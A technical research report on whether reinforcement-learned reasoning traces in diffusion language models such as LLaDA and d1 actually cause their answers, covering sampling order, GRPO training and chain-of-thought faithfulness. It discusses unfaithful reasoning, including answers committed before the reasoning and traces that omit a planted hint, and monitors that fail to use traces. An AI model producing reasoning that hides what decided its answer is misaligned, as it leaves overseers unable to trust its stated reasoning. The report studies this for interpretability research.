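# Do reasoning traces trained by reinforcement learning drive the answers of diffusion language models?

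## How a diffusion model writes reasoning and answer, and what "load-bearing" means

A diffusion language model starts with a draft made only of blanks or random tokens (words or parts of words) and turns the whole draft into readable text over many steps. It fills each gap using the text on both sides. Most language models are instead autoregressive, which means they write one token at a time from left to right, and each new token depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. The diffusion approach comes from image generation, where models start from noise and remove a little of it at each step.

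Both kinds of model can write out their reasoning before answering, and reinforcement learning can make them better at it. In this training, the model produces several responses to a question, a program scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *d1* (Zhao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) applied this training to a large diffusion model with a method called diffu-GRPO, and accuracy rose on school mathematics, small Sudoku puzzles and an arithmetic game.

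A diffusion model's finished response looks much like an autoregressive model's, with reasoning followed by an answer. An autoregressive model also writes them in that order. But a diffusion model may have settled the answer early and filled in the reasoning around it, or settled the two together, and the finished text doesn't show the order. Higher scores therefore don't establish whether the reasoning text produces the answer or only accompanies it. This matters to anyone who hopes to check a model by reading its reasoning, or who attributes the higher scores to better reasoning.

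### Masks, predictions and reveals

Zhao and colleagues started from LLaDA, a masked diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. Nie, Zhu and colleagues trained LLaDA from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens (*Large Language Diffusion Models*, 2025).

Training starts by damaging good text. The procedure draws a number t between 0 and 1 at random, then replaces each token with a mask symbol with probability t, independently of the other tokens. At t = 0.1 a paragraph has a few holes in it; at t = 1 nothing is left. The network, called the mask predictor, reads the damaged text and gives, for every masked position, a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Training drives down this loss:

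loss = − average of [ (1/t) × Σ log p(original token | damaged text) ]

The sum runs over the masked positions only, and the factor 1/t compensates for the few terms that a lightly masked text contributes. Nie and colleagues note that the loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts its data. Because the network trains at every masking rate up to 1, rather than at one fixed rate like older gap-filling networks such as BERT, it can generate text from a fully masked sequence. For instruction-following, training continues in the same way on pairs of prompts and responses, with masks only in the response.

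Generation runs the damage backwards. The user chooses a response length and a number of steps, and the sampler (the program that calls the network again and again) places that many masks after the prompt. One denoising step then has three parts:

1. The network reads the prompt and the current draft and predicts a token for every masked position at once.
2. The sampler ranks these predictions by confidence, meaning the probability that the network gave to its favoured token.
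3. The sampler writes the most confident few into the draft and puts masks back over the rest.

When the model steps from time t to an earlier time s, a fraction s/t of the masked positions stays masked. With 256 masks and 128 equal steps, the first step goes from t = 1 to s = 127/128, so the model turns 254 of its 256 predictions back into masks and keeps two. Each later step reveals two more tokens.

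Nie and colleagues call the third part "low-confidence remasking", a term that is easy to misread. The sampler remasks only predictions from the current step, which no later step has read. Tokens revealed in earlier steps always stay. In theory, the sampler should choose at random which predictions to keep. *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* (2026) describes choosing them by confidence as a later refinement that improves text quality.

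The rule does not depend on a token's position in the text, so the sampler can write a conclusion before the sentence that leads up to it. In a restricted version, block decoding (called semi-autoregressive remasking in the LLaDA paper), the sampler divides the response into consecutive blocks and finishes each before starting the next, so the order can vary only within the current block.

The network gives a separate distribution for each position, so when two tokens appear in the same step, the probability of the pair is the product of two probabilities, each conditional on the draft so far. Suppose the draft reads "the remaining __ stars make __ rows of five", and the likely completions are 40 with 8 and 45 with 9. A sampler that draws each number separately can pick 40 and 9, which are each plausible but don't fit together. He, Welleck and Fried (2026), in *Reasoning with Latent Tokens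 in Diffusion Language Models*, give this independence as the reason revealing several tokens per step lowers quality.

### When a trace is load-bearing

The trace is the reasoning text in the finished response. A trace is load-bearing when a change in its content, under the same prompt, changes the answer in the way the new content implies. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, work with autoregressive models and draw the situation as a causal diagram with two routes from prompt to answer:

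- prompt → trace → answer
- prompt → answer

The second route is the direct path from prompt to answer, which is always open because the network can read the prompt when it predicts the answer, whatever the trace contains. In an autoregressive model that reasons first, the trace can influence the answer, but the answer can't influence the trace. In a masked diffusion model, influence can run in either direction, and the direction can differ from one reasoning token to the next.

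A problem from the appendix of Zhao and colleagues' paper illustrates the definition. A flag has 76 stars: three rows of 8, two rows of 6, and the rest in rows of 5. How many rows of 5 are there? LLaDA's trace adds 24 and 12 to get 36, subtracts that from 76 to get 40, and divides by 5 to get 8. An experimenter could test whether the 40 is load-bearing by changing it to 45, leaving the question alone, and letting the model fill in what follows. If the answer becomes 9, the trace was load-bearing at that point. If the answer stays at 8, the model drew on the question directly or on the earlier sums, and the 40 was not load-bearing.

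As a third possibility, the answer might turn into 3, or into nonsense. The text then has some influence on the answer, but not through its meaning. Networks often perform worse on any odd-looking input, so the definition requires the answer to change in the implied direction, not merely to change.

The place of the edit also matters. Many traces state the result in their last line, just before the marked answer. If changing that result changes the answer, this may show only that the model copies its last line, and the earlier steps could still have no effect. A single edit also shows only whether one trace on one question is load-bearing, so for a model it makes sense to measure the share of traces that are, which may well be high on hard problems and low on easy ones.

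People often run load-bearing together with three other properties.

Whether a trace is correct doesn't determine whether it is load-bearing. The flag trace begins by describing three stars in 8 rows and two stars in 6 rows, which swaps the number of rows with the number of stars per row. The products are the same, so the error does no harm. Zhao and colleagues remark that the model sometimes reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning, and they expect this to become rarer with stronger base models. In such cases the answer may have come by the direct path, but the swapped rows show that a trace can contain an error and still lead to the right answer. A wrong trace can also be fully load-bearing when it leads to the matching wrong answer, and an answer may not depend on its trace even when the trace is flawless.

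A trace can also have predictive value. Anyone who reads "40/5" can tell that the answer will be 8. Jia and colleagues call this property sufficiency and define it as low uncertainty about the answer given the trace, or low H(A | C), where A is the answer and C is the chain of reasoning. A trace that the model composed backwards from a known answer would also be sufficient. They distinguish sufficiency from necessity, which means that the answer depends causally on the trace. They stress that no transcript can establish necessity, because testing it requires changing the trace and observing the answer. This report defines "load-bearing" as necessity with an added requirement about direction.

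The remaining property is honesty, meaning whether the text, read as English, accurately describes the computation. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes "reasoning tokens", the symbols that the network goes on to use, from "reasoning text", the English meaning that a reader finds in them. Training that rewards only the final answer does not reward accurate reasoning text. A trace can therefore contribute to the answer and still omit something that decided it. Jia and colleagues took questions where a planted hint had changed the model's answer and had four other language models judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. It did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, both autoregressive models.

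They then tried to recover this ranking by measuring necessity, which is how far the distribution over answers shifts when the model can no longer attend to its own reasoning. This measure reversed the ranking, with a smaller shift for the model that disclosed the hint more often. They attribute the reversal to a bias in the measure, and they may be right. But they also hold that necessity and the other parts of faithfulness are logically independent. If so, a model that discloses the hint more often need not depend more on its reasoning.

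Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, report a similar gap between what the computation does and what an observer can tell. In a study of code security, they removed from a model's activations a direction associated with spotting a vulnerability. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, which is some evidence that the stated reasoning step had a causal counterpart inside the network. Yet a jury of language models that saw the code, the reasoning and the reference answer graded the same model's analyses with only 42% accuracy, when always giving the most common grade would have scored 53%, so a monitor may be unable to use a trace even if it is load-bearing.

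### What the order of reveals can rule out

Showing that a trace is load-bearing requires an intervention, but observation can sometimes show that parts of it are not. This is possible because a diffusion model's trajectory, the series of partly denoised drafts that led to the response, contains information that the finished text does not. An autoregressive model writes tokens from left to right, so its trajectory can be reconstructed from the finished text. A masked diffusion model's trajectory has to be logged during generation. *Answer First, Reason Later* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction between finished text and trajectory with the terms "displayed order" and "commitment order", where a token commits at the step after which it stays visible for good.

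Suppose the sampler reveals the answer at step k and never changes a revealed token. The network predicts that answer from the prompt and the draft left by step k − 1. Reasoning tokens revealed at step k or later are not in that draft, so they cannot have influenced the answer. When the network predicts the reasoning tokens revealed after step k, its input already includes the answer.

| When the reasoning token appeared | Could the token have influenced the answer? | Could the written answer have influenced the token? |
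|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | Yes | No |
| In the same step | No | No |
| After the answer | No | Yes |

In the middle row, the two tokens may fit together very well because the network predicts both in one pass over the same draft, but neither is available when the network predicts the other.

A "no" in the second column shows that the reasoning came too late to cause the answer. A "yes" shows only that the reasoning was visible in time to matter, and the network may still have ignored it and answered from the prompt.

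Positions that are still blank can also affect what the model predicts elsewhere. He and colleagues trained small diffusion models on logic puzzles and compared the standard design with one in which masked positions could not attend to one another. Without that attention, accuracy fell from 80.2% to 68.1% on Sudoku and from 96.9% to 71.5% on Zebra puzzles (riddles like "who owns the zebra?"). The masked positions had evidently helped the model solve the puzzles. Each one carries a hidden representation of what might go there, which the model uses when predicting other positions. He and colleagues call these masked positions latent tokens.

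When an answer appears early, the network may already have done some computation at the blank positions where the reasoning will later appear, so an early answer does not prove that the model guessed. Yeom and colleagues note that a log of commitments records the order in which tokens become visible but not the order of internal computation, and that an answer committed after a few steps may rest on several full passes over the question. The later text still did not cause the answer, because it did not exist when the answer was chosen, and rewriting it afterwards would leave the answer unchanged.

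The same mechanism adds a caveat to the first row of the table. An answer position that is still masked also has a hidden representation, which the network can use while predicting the reasoning. So a provisional answer inside the network might shape reasoning that is written before the answer, although the written answer itself can't.

All of this depends on revealed tokens staying fixed, and some models can change them. The model in *Don't Settle Too Early* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores every token at each step and masks the low-scoring ones again, including tokens it revealed in earlier steps. DiffusionGemma, a 26-billion-parameter model from Google, differs even more from LLaDA. *DiffusionGemma Explained* (Gao) describes it as a uniform-state model with self-conditioning, which means that it works on random tokens instead of masks and passes a summary of its last predictions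 into the next step.

When a diffusion model can revise its answer, the last step at which the answer changed doesn't reliably mark when it was settled, because later reasoning may have led the model to keep it. If the model could have revised the answer at step 60 but didn't, the reasoning visible at that step may be why.

### The decoding schedule of d1

For a response of N tokens, Zhao and colleagues use N/2 denoising steps. They divide the response into blocks of 32 tokens, and at each step they reveal the two tokens in the current block that the model predicts with the most confidence. They adopted the blocks because the results were slightly better that way, so any effect on the relation between reasoning and answer is unintended.

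During reinforcement learning, the response length was 256 tokens, divided into eight blocks of 32. The model filled two tokens per step, so each block took 16 steps and the whole response took 128. Steps 1 to 16 filled positions 1 to 32, steps 17 to 32 filled positions 33 to 64, and so on.

If a one-token answer is at position 200 and reasoning fills the 199 positions before it, the answer falls in the seventh block, which covers positions 193 to 224 and is filled in during steps 97 to 112. By the end of step 96, the sampler has revealed positions 1 to 192 and will not change them. The answer can therefore depend on those 192 reasoning tokens, but they cannot depend on the written answer. The other seven reasoning tokens, at positions 193 to 199, may be revealed before the answer, in the same step, or after it. At most, this uncertainty affects 31 reasoning tokens, when the answer is in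 the last position of its block.

d1's reasoning and answer are literally "jointly denoised" only where their tokens are in the same block. Across blocks, the model writes from left to right like an autoregressive one, but in chunks of 32 tokens. The exception is that the draft at step 1 already contains the masks (blank positions) of all eight blocks, including the answer's position, so a provisional answer could in principle take part in the computation from the start.

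Without block boundaries, the answer's late position no longer ensures that the reasoning before it is written first. If the whole response is one block, the same 128 steps still reveal two tokens each, but position 200 can be filled from the first step. The model could reveal the answer and one other token in that step, before the remaining 254.

Yeom and colleagues observed this when they ran LLaDA-8B on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, with 512 positions and 512 steps. They call a response answer-first when the answer commits before the median token of the reasoning printed ahead of it. With no restriction on order, 73.9% of responses were answer-first. The answer typically committed 23% of the way through the process and the median reasoning token halfway through, and the model filled 77% of the reasoning positions after the answer. With blocks of 32, no responses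 were answer-first, and the answer committed about 95% of the way through. The model had not been trained with diffu-GRPO, so these figures are only a guide to what the two decoding rules would do after such training.

Even when a model is free to answer first, it does not always do so. In the same unrestricted setting, the share of reasoning that LLaDA wrote after the answer fell to 2% when it had 1,024 positions to fill. The share was also 2% for Dream-7B, a diffusion model adapted from an autoregressive one, with 512 positions. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) suggests that answers might come late even without a rule requiring it, because the confidence rule postpones uncertain tokens and the final answer is often among the most uncertain.

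Even with d1's blocks, the sampler can reveal the answer before the reasoning when the response is short. If the reasoning is 20 tokens long and the answer is at position 25, both are in the first block, and the sampler may reveal them in any order over the same 16 steps. Block decoding then gives no more assurance that the reasoning comes first than free decoding does. When Yeom and colleagues asked LLaDA for an answer with no reasoning, the output was seven tokens long, and on all 250 questions free decoding and decoding in blocks of 32 produced the same tokens at the same steps.

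## What diffu-GRPO rewards and which predictions it trains

The decoding schedule determines which text is in the draft when a model writes its answer, and the model learns in training how much to rely on that text. In d1's reinforcement learning stage, a program scores complete responses with the reasoning written out. The update then uses predictions that the network makes with the entire response blank, so it adjusts the probability of the answer when no reasoning is visible.

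### The supervised stage

d1 trains LLaDA-8B-Instruct in two stages, and Zhao and colleagues also test each stage on its own. The supervised stage uses s1K, a set of 1,000 questions with worked solutions that check intermediate results and back out of dead ends. Training goes through the set 20 times, in 2,460 steps, and cuts off solutions at 4,096 tokens.

The loss is the one used to train LLaDA to follow instructions, with masks only in the response. It is weighted by 1/t, where t is the masking rate, so that every masking rate counts equally towards training the answer token. On average, half the trace is visible when the network predicts the answer. The network also learns to predict the reasoning from the answer, because it often has to restore masked reasoning while the answer is visible. A 256-token response is fully masked in only about one of every 257 draws.

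### How GRPO works

In the second stage the model has no worked solutions to imitate and learns from its own samples. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the underlying method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), for autoregressive models. An older method, PPO, trains an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect on each question and judges responses against that estimate. GRPO does without this network, which, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, is another copy of the language model, and compares each response with others to the same question. One round goes as follows:

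1. The model samples a group of G responses to a question, and a program gives each a reward r.
2. Each response gets an advantage, A = r − (average reward of the group).
3. The update makes the tokens of responses with a positive advantage more likely and those of responses with a negative advantage less likely.

The original method also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Zhao and colleagues leave out this division because it biases the gradient. This matters on Countdown, a game in which the model must combine three given numbers to reach a target. A correct equation scores 1, and an equation that uses the right numbers but misses the target scores 0.1. If one response in a group of four scores 0.1 and the others score 0, its advantage is 0.075. Dividing by the standard deviation would raise that to about 1.7, the same advantage a correct equation would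 get if the other three responses scored 0.

GRPO then limits how far one batch of samples can move the model. For each token it computes a ratio, ρ, which is the token's probability under the current network divided by its probability under the network that produced the samples. The token contributes this amount to the objective:

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε were 0.2, a token's contribution would stop growing once its probability had risen by 20% if the advantage were positive, and would stop changing once its probability had fallen by 20% if the advantage were negative. This limit matters because sampling is slow, so training reuses each batch for several updates. The KL penalty also subtracts β times a measure of how far the model's predictions have moved from those of a fixed reference model, usually the model from before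 this stage.

### The missing likelihood

GRPO needs the probability of every token in a response. An autoregressive model computes all of these probabilities in one pass over the finished response, and their product is the probability of the response.

A masked diffusion model has no such shortcut. To write 256 tokens under d1's schedule, the sampler calls the network 128 times, each time on a different draft. The same text can also be revealed in many different orders, and its exact probability would have to account for all of them. *GDSD* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls the intractability of this probability the central obstacle to reinforcement learning on diffusion language models. LLaDA's developers estimated the probability of a response by averaging over 128 randomly masked copies of it, but Zhao and colleagues judge that too slow and memory-intensive to repeat at every update.

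diffu-GRPO makes do with one pass. It takes a finished response, replaces every token in it with a mask, and also masks each token of the prompt with probability 0.15. The network reads the result once. At each position, the method looks up the probability that the network gives to the token that stood there in the finished response. Writing q′ for the damaged prompt and o_k for the k-th token of the response, the estimate is:

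log p(response) ≈ Σ log p(o_k | q′, whole response masked)

Adding up the logarithms amounts to multiplying the probabilities as if the tokens were independent, which physicists and statisticians call a mean-field approximation. Karimi Monsefi, Culver and colleagues (2026), in *DACA-GRPO*, describe it as predicting all tokens from "zero inter-token context". The full objective puts these one-pass probabilities wherever GRPO has the autoregressive ones:

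objective = average over responses i and their tokens k of [ min( ρ_ik A_i, clip(ρ_ik, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i ) ] − β × KL

ρ_ik = p_current(o_ik | q′, masked response) / p_old(o_ik | q′, masked response)

The objective averages over the tokens of each response, then over the responses. The KL penalty uses the same one-pass probabilities, so it also compares the networks only on a blank response.

Each update draws a new set of prompt masks, so repeated updates on one batch work from slightly different inputs. Zhao and colleagues regard this as regularization that guards against overfitting the batch. They say they could make 12 or even 24 updates per batch without losing performance, while about 2 is common. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, masking probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 did slightly better than no masking, while 0.5 and 0.7 made training unstable. In *MMaDA*, Yang, Tian and colleagues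 (2025) object that a model in use always has the whole question, so masking part of it adds randomness with little relevance to the task.

Most of the other settings are conventional. Zhao and colleagues train a separate model for each task, with 7,700 gradient updates for GSM8K, 6,600 for competition mathematics, 5,000 for Countdown and 3,800 for Sudoku. They use a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and rank-128 LoRA, which adds small matrices to the network and trains only those. Each of eight GPUs handles six responses at a time and accumulates gradients over two such batches. The group size, ε and β appear only in the released code.

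The shortcut has drawn criticism as an estimate. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) argues more generally that token-by-token terms from a diffusion model cannot validly replace the left-to-right probabilities in GRPO, but that a bound on the probability of the whole sequence can. Tang and colleagues cite it as showing that the fully masked estimator performs worse than estimators built on that bound. The survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (October 2026) lists seven other methods that refine the estimation. Most of this criticism concerns accuracy and stability, and does not settle how the estimator affects the model's use of its own reasoning.

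### What earns a reward

All of d1's rewards are verifiable, meaning that a program computes them by checking the output.

| Task | Points for form | Points for the solution |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.125 for each correctly placed tag around the reasoning and the answer, with small deductions for text after the closing tags; 0.5 for the right general layout; 0.5 for exact line breaks; 0.5 if the answer is an integer | 2.0 if the answer matches the known one |
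| Competition mathematics | 1.0 for a boxed answer inside answer tags; 0.75 for tags without a box; 0.5 for a box without tags; 0.25 for neither | 2.0 if the boxed answer is correct |
| Countdown | None | 1.0 for an equation that reaches the target with exactly the given numbers; 0.1 if it uses the right numbers but misses |
| Sudoku | None | The fraction of empty cells filled correctly |
| Programming | As for GSM8K's tags, plus 0.5 if the program is inside answer tags; 0 if the code isn't marked as Python | The fraction of unit tests passed; 0 if the code uses a blocked module |

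On GSM8K, a correct answer in the required format, including four tags, earns 4 points, 2 for the format and 2 for the number. The layout reward checks that a section is marked as reasoning, but not what the section contains. A response with two sentences about the weather between the reasoning tags, followed by the correct integer, would get the full 4 points. On Countdown and Sudoku, including a reasoning section earns nothing. A Countdown answer is itself an equation, though, so the program does check the arithmetic in the answer.

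This is common practice beyond d1. Yang and colleagues, for example, give 2.0 points for a correct GSM8K answer and 0.5 for the format. A program can check an integer reliably with little compute, whereas judging reasoning would take more compute and be less reliable. Reasoning can therefore gain or lose probability only through the answers it happens to accompany.

Take the flag problem again, with 76 stars in three rows of 8, two rows of 6 and the rest in rows of 5. Suppose the model samples four responses, all in perfect form:

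- The first does every sum correctly and answers 8.
- Another confuses rows with stars per row, as LLaDA did, and answers 8.
- Another correctly reaches 40 remaining stars, then divides wrongly and answers 9.
- The last forgets the rows of 6 and answers 10.

The rewards are 4, 4, 2 and 2. Their average is 3, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and every token in a response gets that response's advantage. The confused description of the rows gets +1 because an 8 follows it. The correct subtraction gets −1 because it is in the response that ends in 9. If all four responses had answered 8, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the group.

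Over many groups these accidents can average out. If correct sums usually lead to correct answers, the sums will appear more often in responses with a positive advantage, and training will make them more probable. The same averaging favours any wording that tends to occur alongside correct answers, even if it doesn't help produce them. A trace that the model wrote after settling on its answer would get the same advantage as one that led to the answer.

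### Why the update trains the direct path

What follows is an inference from the formula and not an experimental finding.

When GRPO trains an autoregressive model, the update for an answer token depends on the probability of that token given the prompt and the finished trace. If the advantage is positive, the update strengthens whatever computation gets the network from those inputs to the answer, whether it uses the trace, the question directly, or both.

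In diffu-GRPO, the corresponding probability is the answer token's probability given the damaged prompt and a blank response. When the advantage is positive, the update raises this probability. The trace the model wrote isn't in the input, so this part of the update can't train the network to use it. Information about the question comes only from the prompt, so the update strengthens the direct path from prompt to answer.

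| What the objective can adjust | Autoregressive GRPO | diffu-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens, given the prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Later reasoning tokens, given earlier ones | Yes | No |
| The answer, given the written trace | Yes | No |
| The answer, given the prompt and no trace | No | Yes |

A rough calculation suggests the training pressure may be strongest where the trace matters most. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the network's raw score for that token is 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. In an invented example, the network gives 8 a probability of 0.97 when the trace is visible and 0.10 when the response is blank. The gradient would then be 0.03 for the first prediction and 0.90 for the second, thirty times as large. Any problem the model can solve only with written steps will show a gap of this kind.

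One feature of the estimator that obscures this effect is its dependence on position. With a blank response, position 200 might hold the answer, a word of reasoning or padding, which is partly why the probability of an 8 there is low. The update can therefore raise that probability by making the answer more likely to fall at position 200, without making 8 more likely as the answer. However, the advantages in a group add up to zero. If correct and incorrect responses of similar length put their answers at the same position, their effects on the answer's position largely cancel, while their effects on whether the answer is 8 or 9 remain.

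The other is prompt masking. The flag question gives 76, three, 8, two and 6 once each and 5 twice. If each number is one token, a masking rate of 0.15 leaves all six quantities readable in only about 43% of updates. In the other updates, the network can't calculate the answer properly by any route, yet the update still makes 8 more likely. Some of what it learns from these updates would be guessing from the remaining words, which is also a direct path from prompt to answer, though a poor one.

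Yang and colleagues make a similar argument, writing that d1's masking means the model is "effectively trained only on the initial denoising step", which could make it behave more like a single-step predictor. They object that this wastes the model's ability to work over many steps. The same observation is a reason to doubt that the answer depends on the trace after this training, but they present it as a contention and don't measure how strong that dependence is.

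### Replies to the argument

The strongest reply is that the samples still come from full denoising. In the flag example, by the time the model revealed an answer late in the text, it could use nearly all the reasoning before it. If sound sums helped it reach 8, they appear in the responses that get a positive advantage, and the update makes them more likely. The answer is also only a small part of the objective. In a response of 100 tokens with a one-token answer, 99 terms concern reasoning and formatting. The model could thus learn to write better traces while its ability to use them stayed the same. Accuracy would rise, and the answers would depend on the traces at least as much as before.

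This seems right, so the formula alone can't show that diffu-GRPO makes answers depend less on traces. It shows that the method trains the writing of traces and the direct path at the same time, but not which of them accounts for a given gain. The method also trains each reasoning token without reference to the others. When the update raises the probability of 40 and of the 8 that follows, it computes both probabilities from a blank response, so the network has to get the connection between them from its earlier training.

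Another reply is that the network uses the same weights at every masking level. That earlier training, in pretraining and the supervised stage, taught it to predict answers with all or part of the trace visible, and a change made on blank responses will carry over to those predictions to some extent. This could well improve them, since learning to recognise from the question that the last step is a division, for example, would help with or without a trace. It could also do harm, because a network that gets better at answering from the question might give less weight to the trace. The KL penalty offers little protection against this. It restrains the direct path by discouraging large changes to the predictions for blank responses, but it never compares the networks on a response with the reasoning filled in.

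One could also object that the estimator is only a training device and need not describe how the model behaves in use. Tang and colleagues make a related point about estimators that use partly masked text. The sampler reveals tokens in blocks and by confidence, so it draws from a different distribution than the one training adjusts, and they regard this mismatch as a source of bias. The mismatch is extreme for diffu-GRPO. The network receives a fully blank response only once per generation, at the first step, and d1's sampler keeps two of the 256 predictions made then, both in the first block of 32 positions. If the answer is at position 200, the sampler discards the blank-response prediction that training adjusted and uses one made after the first 192 tokens are in place.

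So d1 never uses the trained prediction itself for a late answer, and training that prediction can affect the answer only through the shared weights. This weakens the argument from the formula but doesn't refute it. When the trace contains the correct sums, the direct path and the trace both lead to 8, so a stronger direct path wouldn't change the output. Its effect would be visible only when the two disagree, for instance after an experimenter changed the 40 to 45. A model with a strengthened direct path might then be more likely to still answer 8.

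### Whether anyone has measured the effect

A direct test would measure, in the same model before and after diffu-GRPO, the probability of the correct answer when the whole response is blank and how often the answer changes to match an edit to the trace. If the blank-response probability rose and the answers matched fewer edits, the concern would be justified. If the probability rose but the answers matched edits as often as before, training would have improved the model's ability to predict the answer without the trace, but not reduced the trace's influence. Zhao and colleagues report neither measurement, and their reward curves, accuracy and sample responses are compatible with both outcomes.

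Karimi Monsefi and colleagues provide less direct evidence. They averaged the log-probabilities from diffu-GRPO's fully masked predictions with those from predictions made with three quarters of the response visible. In their runs on GSM8K, this raised accuracy from 72.1% to 74.6% with 128 tokens, from 79.2% to 81.6% with 256, and from 79.8% to 81.5% with 512. The gain doesn't show that answers came to depend more on traces, because the visible text can include the answer while the network predicts the reasoning, and the extra passes may help simply by making the log-probability estimate less biased.

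They also chose not to use the richer version on Sudoku and Countdown. The outputs are so short that the rest is almost determined once three quarters is visible. They found that training then pushes the model to fill in trivial gaps, which fails when it has to start from a blank response. Showing the model more of the text during training can thus teach it to complete a solution that is already there, and this doesn't test reasoning any more than guessing the answer from the question does.

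## How later reinforcement learning methods assign credit to denoising steps

diffu-GRPO scores the answer on a blank response, so its updates can't directly strengthen the step from written reasoning to answer. Most later methods put some of the model's own text back into the input. They differ in how much of the trace the network can read when an update adjusts the answer token, from a random share to nearly all of it.

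*Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (Raajesh, Shah and colleagues, 2026) sorts these methods into two families. Evidence-bound methods mask random parts of the finished response and score the masked tokens. Trajectory-based methods score each token on the intermediate draft from which the network predicted it during sampling.

### Scoring on random maskings

GRPO needs the probability of a response, but a diffusion model can write the same response in many orders. Suppose there are two equally likely orders, and the model would produce the response with probability 0.4 in one and 0.1 in the other. The probability of the response is the average, 0.25, whose natural logarithm is −1.39. Averaging the two logarithms instead gives −1.61. An average of logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of the average, so it is a lower bound on the true log-probability. It is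 also much easier to estimate, because a program can sample a few orders instead of adding up all of them.

For a masked diffusion model, this evidence lower bound (ELBO) is LLaDA's training loss with the sign reversed, computed here on the model's own responses. It keeps the factor 1/t, where t is the masking rate. As in d1's supervised stage, half the trace is visible to the network on average when it predicts the answer, so part of the update trains its prediction of the answer given the trace.

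Updates vary widely around this average, because those that train the step from a nearly complete trace to the answer are rare and large. Tang and colleagues note that such methods can work with as few as four maskings per response. In a long response, a random masking covers the answer and leaves at least three quarters of the trace visible about once in 32 draws, so four independent draws include such a case about 12% of the time. When one occurs, the factor 1/t gives it at least four times the weight of a fully masked draft.

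Random masking also trains the model to predict reasoning from the answer, because a given reasoning token is masked while the answer is visible as often as the reverse. A positive advantage for the flag response therefore makes 8 more likely after "40/5", and also makes "40/5" more likely before an 8. With d1's block decoding, the sampler never uses a written answer to predict reasoning in an earlier block, so when the answer comes late, much of this reverse training is on predictions the model won't make in use.

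Tang and colleagues count this among the mismatches between training and sampling that bias the update, along with the gap between the bound and the true log-probability. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FEROM*, measured how much the order of filling positions matters. They took 56 half-finished blocks from LLaDA's code responses, each with 16 positions unfilled, and computed a reference gradient by summing over every order in which the sampler could have finished the block. Gradients from random masking agreed less well with the reference than gradients from orders the model favoured, and those from left-to-right scoring generally fell in between.

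Tang and colleagues' own method, GDSD, trains the new network to match adjusted predictions from the old one, instead of using the evidence bound as a probability. It takes the old network's predictions on randomly masked copies of a response and raises or lowers their log-probability in proportion to the response's advantage. They report accuracy gains over earlier evidence-bound methods of up to 19.6% on planning tasks with Dream-7B, and of 0.6% to 5% with LLaDA. Because the masks are still random, GDSD changes how the update uses these predictions but not how much of the trace is visible to the network when it makes them.

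The weaker results cited for fully masked scoring may mean that a visible trace helps, but they fit equally well with the bound being a better estimate of the response's probability.

### Scoring along the sampler's path

TraceRL (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Revolutionizing Reinforcement Learning Framework for Diffusion Large Language Models*) records the step at which each token appeared. To score a token, it gives the network the tokens from earlier steps and masks everything else. Under d1's schedule, it would score an answer at position 200 with at least the 192 tokens of the first six blocks visible.

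Doing this exactly would take one pass of the network for each of d1's 128 steps, so TraceRL merges every s consecutive steps and scores their tokens as if they had appeared together. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with six tokens that appear at steps 1, 3, 1, 2, 4 and 4. With s = 2, the token from step 3 and the two from step 4 fall into one group. The sampler could see the step-3 token when it chose the step-4 tokens, but the update masks that token when scoring them. If step 3 supplied the last number of a calculation and step 4 the answer, the update would not train the model to predict the answer from that number.

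d2, a method from 2025, makes the same trade with a procedure called StepMerge. As Chen, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Reasoning in Diffusion Large Language Models is Concentrated in Dynamic Confusion Zones*, explain, StepMerge divides the trajectory into segments. For each segment it takes the draft at the end, masks the tokens that appeared during the segment, and runs the network on the result. In Raajesh and colleagues' implementation, the 128 steps form 32 segments of four steps and eight tokens each, and an update uses 12 of the segment boundaries. For the answer at position 200, this masks at most seven other tokens that the sampler might have had in view. If the selection is even, however, a one-token answer is scored in only about three of every eight updates.

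Wang and colleagues tested whether the choice of drafts matters by fine-tuning models on 2,000 worked solutions, without reinforcement learning, and measuring accuracy on MATH-500 with prompts that don't ask for reasoning. With the same amount of computation each time, Dream-7B scored 45.1% with random masking, 52.6% with left-to-right blocks of 16 tokens, and 54.4% with its own reveal order. Most of the gain came from showing the earlier text and masking the later text, and the model's preferred order added 1.8 points. SDAR-4B, which always works in blocks of four tokens, scored 71.3% with its own order and 70.4% with ordinary block training.

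This is good evidence that the visible text matters for accuracy. It doesn't show that the fine-tuned model relies more on its reasoning, since any model should do better after training on the kind of draft it will encounter in use.

Wang and colleagues' TraceRL can also change the size of the credit by replacing GRPO's shared advantage with one based on a value model, a second diffusion network trained to predict the reward from the draft so far. With the default settings, a token's advantage is the reward still to come minus this prediction. Suppose a correct answer has a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and the value model predicts 0.95 from the draft. A token then gets an advantage of +0.05 if the answer is correct and −0.95 if it is wrong. This penalizes a mistake at the end of a sound trace far more than a shared advantage would.

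### Concentrating updates on "confusion zones"

Chen and colleagues object that d2 spaces its segments evenly, which treats every step as equally important. They tracked the model's uncertainty while it solved GSM8K problems, using the spread of its predictions (entropy) and the gap in probability between its two most probable tokens. Uncertainty was higher and more erratic in wrong responses than in correct ones. The peaks in wrong responses, which they call "zones of confusion", moved to later steps as training went on.

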